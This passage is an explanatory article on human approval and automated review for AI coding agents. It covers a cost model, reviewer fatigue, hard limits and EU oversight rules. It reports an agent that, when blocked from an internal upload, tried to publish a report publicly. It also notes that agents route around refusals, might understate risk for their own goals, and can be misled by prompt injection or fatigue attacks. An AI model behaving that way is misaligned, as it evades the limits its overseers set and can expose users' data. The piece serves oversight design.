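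The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Without it, deleting old database rows would count as harm caused by the agent even when the developer had intended the deletion.

Among the sessions Anthropic examined, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level the company tested.

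Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had opted in to sharing data, so these are not rates for ordinary use. The difference between the modes could reflect differences in what gets flagged. Suppose each mode had 10 harmful sessions, all flagged, and the systems also flagged 150 harmless manual sessions and 410 harmless auto mode sessions. The harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even if the two modes were equally safe.

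Anthropic doesn't report assigning users to modes at random. Some engineers switch to manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage, and that alone could make manual sessions look worse. The article doesn't give the number of sessions, and a model did the grading. The comparison is some evidence against assuming manual approval is safer, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

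### The rule

Suppose an action has a probability p of causing a loss L. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the reviewer stops a share d of harmful actions, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the request has costs of its own. Asking is better when:

p × d × L > I + W + R

- d is the reviewer detection rate.
- I is the interruption cost.
- W is the cost of delay while the agent waits.
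- R is the expected cost of wrongly refused actions, which is the chance that the reviewer refuses a harmless action multiplied by what that refusal costs.

This example assumes that a command has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss and that an interruption costs $1. The detection rates below 100% come from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | Value of the review |
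|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | $10.00 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | $1.70 |
| All testers | 13.6% | $1.36 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.50 |

If delay and wrong refusals cost nothing, the request is worthwhile when the detection rate is above 10%. But if the reviewer refuses one harmless command in 50, and each refusal wastes $20 of work, R adds about 40 cents. The request then costs $1.40, slightly more than the average tester's review is worth.

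The result depends just as strongly on the probability of harm. If only one command in 10,000 were harmful, the same review would be worth at most 17 cents for these testers. A better display could also raise the detection rate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of the 290 reports it analyses partly to prompts that showed a command instead of its effect on files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" does not show what the script will do.

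### Adding an automated check

An automated check can make human review more valuable by choosing which actions to send to a person. Suppose it flags 1% of all actions and 89% of harmful ones. The 89% is auto mode's result on the planted commands, while the 1% is another assumption. Out of 100,000 actions:

- 100 are harmful, and the check flags 89 of them.
- It flags 1,000 actions in total, so 8.9% of flagged actions are harmful.
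- Each flagged action has an expected loss of $890.

If the reviewer's detection rate is only 5%, reviewing a flagged action is worth $44.50 and reviewing an unflagged one is worth about 6 cents. Even with a perfect reviewer, reviewing an unflagged action would be worth only $1.11.

The value of a review depends much more on the flag rate than on the share of harmful actions the check catches. If the check flagged 5% of all actions, a review at 5% detection would be worth $8.90. The share of harmful actions caught varies less between tests. Auto mode caught 83% of a small set of real overreaching actions. It caught 93% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened it. With those figures instead of 89%, a review would be worth between $41.50 and $46.50.

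However, the $44.50 value of a review is measured only against letting the flagged action run, and the system could also block the action. The next table compares the policies over 100,000 actions, assuming 5% detection, no wrong refusals by reviewers, and a $20 cost whenever the check blocks a harmless action.

| Policy | Harm that gets through | Interruptions | Harmless actions blocked | Total |
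|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Ask about everything | $950,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $1,050,000 |
| Ask about flagged actions | $955,500 | $1,000 | $0 | $956,500 |
| Block flagged actions | $110,000 | $0 | $18,220 | $128,220 |

Asking about every action is worse than never asking. Asking only about flagged actions prevents almost as much harm as asking about all of them, with 1% of the interruptions, but blocking flagged actions is far better than either way of asking. At this detection rate, asking about flagged actions is better than blocking them only if wrongly blocking a harmless action costs more than about $929.

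The balance shifts toward asking if people pay more attention to rare, well-chosen requests. At a 90% detection rate, asking is better once wrongly blocking an action costs more than about $99. Asking is also better when only the user knows what they meant.

When an action is blocked, the agent usually tries another approach, so a mistaken block may waste only one attempt. Blocking is therefore a sensible first response, and the agent can still ask the user if it can't find another way.

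### What each request takes from later ones

The rule so far treats each request separately. If a needless request makes the reviewer less careful, it also reduces the value of later ones. This future-attention cost (A) is the drop in the detection rate multiplied by the expected loss, added up over all later requests:

p × d × L > I + W + R + A

The testers' detection rate fell by about 12 percentage points over roughly 50 prompts. If the prompts caused a steady fall, each one lowered the rate by 0.24 points. With 30 similar requests to come, each with an expected loss of $10, the future-attention cost is 30 × 0.0024 × $10, or 72 cents. This raises the total cost of the first request to $1.72, just above its $1.70 value.

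If the 30 later requests are about flagged actions with expected losses of $890, the future-attention cost rises to about $64. Routine approvals can therefore be most harmful when they come before important ones. These figures are illustrative, since fatigue may not explain the whole fall and a break might restore a reviewer's attention.

Steyvers and Mayer model a similar effect in people who receive advice from an AI. Their model tracks engagement, the probability that a person follows the advice. Needless advice lowers engagement, and advice that prevents a mistake raises it:

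- After needless advice: new engagement = engagement × (1 − η)
- After useful advice: new engagement = engagement + (1 − engagement) × η

The parameter η sets how fast engagement changes. With their standard value of 0.3, three needless pieces of advice reduce engagement from 100% to about 34%, and one useful piece then raises it to 54%.

In the standard simulation, people always made the right decision in familiar situations but only 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. They made 86.6% of decisions correctly when the AI planned ahead and gave advice about half the time, compared with 83.6% when it always gave advice and 65.1% when it never did. When people often made mistakes even in familiar situations, the planning AI gave advice every time, so limiting interruptions should not mean withholding help that people need.

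The model assumes that the advice is always right and that people can tell whether they needed it. An approval request gives weaker feedback because a developer who approves a harmful command may not discover the damage for weeks. Steyvers and Mayer have not tested the model on people.

Turan applies a simpler model of fatigue to approvals. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. If the reviewer tires after 25 requests, the safest policy is to ask about roughly 64% of the 125 actions, which lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when asking about all 125.

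An attacker could exploit this kind of fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, a malicious action arrives after 50 harmless ones. If the system requests approval for 88% of harmless actions, the reviewer is tired by then, and the malicious action gets through 40% of the time. If it requests approval for only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and stops the malicious action.

Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve. The two models also suggest different remedies. In Steyvers and Mayer's model, a useful request restores attention, so choosing requests well could keep a reviewer alert all day. In Turan's model, even a useful request tires the reviewer, so the system has to ask less often.

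### Allow, check, batch, ask or forbid

A system can use the rule to sort actions in advance, so that nobody has to calculate expected losses while an agent is working.

| Treatment | Suitable actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Easily reversed, with little to lose | Editing a project file under version control |
| Check automatically | Usually harmless, but too varied to allow in advance | Running an unfamiliar command |
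| Batch | Able to wait, and similar enough to review together | Deleting several local branches |
| Ask | Potentially serious, and dependent on what the user wants | Deleting a named branch on the shared server |
| Forbid | Capable of a loss nobody is prepared to accept | Sending passwords to a stranger |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which the system first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and sends any remaining actions to a person. The order matters because, if the rules that allow actions came first, a broad permission for Python commands could let through a script that did something forbidden. Auto mode suspends such broad permissions for this reason.

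An automated check between the allow rules and the person can further reduce the number of requests. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a similar reviewer, says only a small share of actions need this check because approved lists and sandboxing cover many commands. The company also runs the same test cases repeatedly. When the reviewer's decisions on an action are split, such as six allowed and four blocked, Cursor usually finds that its policy was too vague.

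Batching spreads the cost of one interruption over several decisions. At a 5% detection rate, reviewing one of the $10 risks from the example is worth 50 cents and costs $1. Reviewing ten together is worth $5 and might cost $2. But the gain disappears if the person skims the list and the detection rate falls to 2%. Batching is also unsuitable when delaying an action is costly.

When the system asks for approval, it needs a default in case nobody answers. If a command would delete something as important as the user's home directory, the terminal version of auto mode shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody responds, it denies the command and the agent continues with other work. Pressing any key stops the countdown, which gives the user time to read the command.

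### Losses that call for a fixed limit

Expected value is a poor guide to catastrophic losses because it depends on a probability too small to measure in practice. Suppose an action could cause a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $100 if the probability is one in a million, but $10,000 if it is one in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the probability is below one in a million, a company would need about three million trials without a disaster, all under the same conditions.

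An average also hides the risk of ruin. A company that loses $100 million may go bankrupt, and the minutes its developers saved on earlier approvals won't undo that. Other losses, such as a death or the exposure of someone's medical records, have no agreed price. A fixed limit avoids these calculations by forbidding the action regardless of the estimate.

Asking a person for approval is not an adequate substitute for limiting what the agent can do, because at the testers' average detection rate of 13.6%, people would still approve more than 86% of catastrophic commands. Auto mode therefore has "hard denies", actions it blocks outright, such as sending code or secrets outside the company. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

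The software has to enforce the limit. Anthropic warns that auto mode can lose a limit the user stated in conversation when it shortens the conversation to save space, and recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

A limit should also cover an effect, such as deleting a folder, rather than one particular command. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when an action is refused. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Claude Code's special protection for important folders applies to only two deletion commands, so other commands can still delete those folders. Anthropic recommends using the operating system to restrict what an agent can reach.

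Fixed limits also stop some legitimate work, and if they stop too much, people will look for ways around them. Claude Code has a setting, with "even more dangerously skip permissions" in its name, that removes the prompt for deleting important folders when permission checks are already off. A limit that users can remove this way protects them from a mistaken command, but not from their own decision to take the risk.

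### Why the agent's own estimate isn't enough

An agent could estimate the risk of each action and ask for approval only when the estimate is high. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Agent Framework supports a version of this, in which an agent calls on a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. This can be useful, but it fails when the agent is wrong about the situation, such as when it mistakes a shared branch for its own and concludes that deleting it is safe.

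An overconfident agent undervalues a review, just as it undervalues the answer to a question. An attacker can cause the same error through prompt injection. An agent pursuing its own goal would also have a reason to report a low risk.

For these reasons, Anthropic gives auto mode's reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's actions, but hides the agent's explanations of why an action is safe. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the reviewer did worse on a test of overreaching actions. When the reviewer was given only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest overreaching actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

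However, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. The reviewer may also share some of the agent's blind spots, since both are Claude models by default.

It is safer if a high estimate from the agent can add a review to those the rules require, but a low estimate cannot cancel one. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest ones, so the agent's uncertainty does seem to be informative. But Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

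### Reasons to ask that the rule leaves out

The rule includes only the harm that approval prevents, but asking for approval is also a way to get consent. A person is entitled to decide whether an assistant spends their money or reads their private messages. A detection rate makes little sense here, because there may be no wrong answer to detect. The assistant should ask even if the person nearly always agrees, unless they have already given permission that clearly covers the action.

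Approval also supports accountability by recording who made a decision. That record is useful only if the person had the time, information and authority to decide properly. If a company asks an employee to approve hundreds of commands a day, the approvals may do little to prevent an accident, even though they identify someone to blame afterward.

In some cases the law requires human oversight regardless of the calculated result. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively during use. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

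Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves room for automated checks and for human approval of only selected actions. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although there are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

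These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk, but an agent that does high-risk work might.

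The law also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will pay attention. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A warning about over-reliance may do little to help a reviewer who has to clear 300 requests in a morning.

The person who answers a request may not be the one a mistake would harm. L should include losses to everyone, but adding them together doesn't give those people a say. A hospital employee can approve an agent's access to medical records without the patients knowing. Anthropic's harm scale has a related gap. All its published examples describe damage to a user's files or a company's assets, and it is unclear how a serious injury to one outsider would score.

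Before deleting the branches, the agent could ask the colleagues who created them instead of the developer who wants them gone. The colleagues are more likely to know whether anyone still needs the work, but the agent would be interrupting people who never asked for its help.
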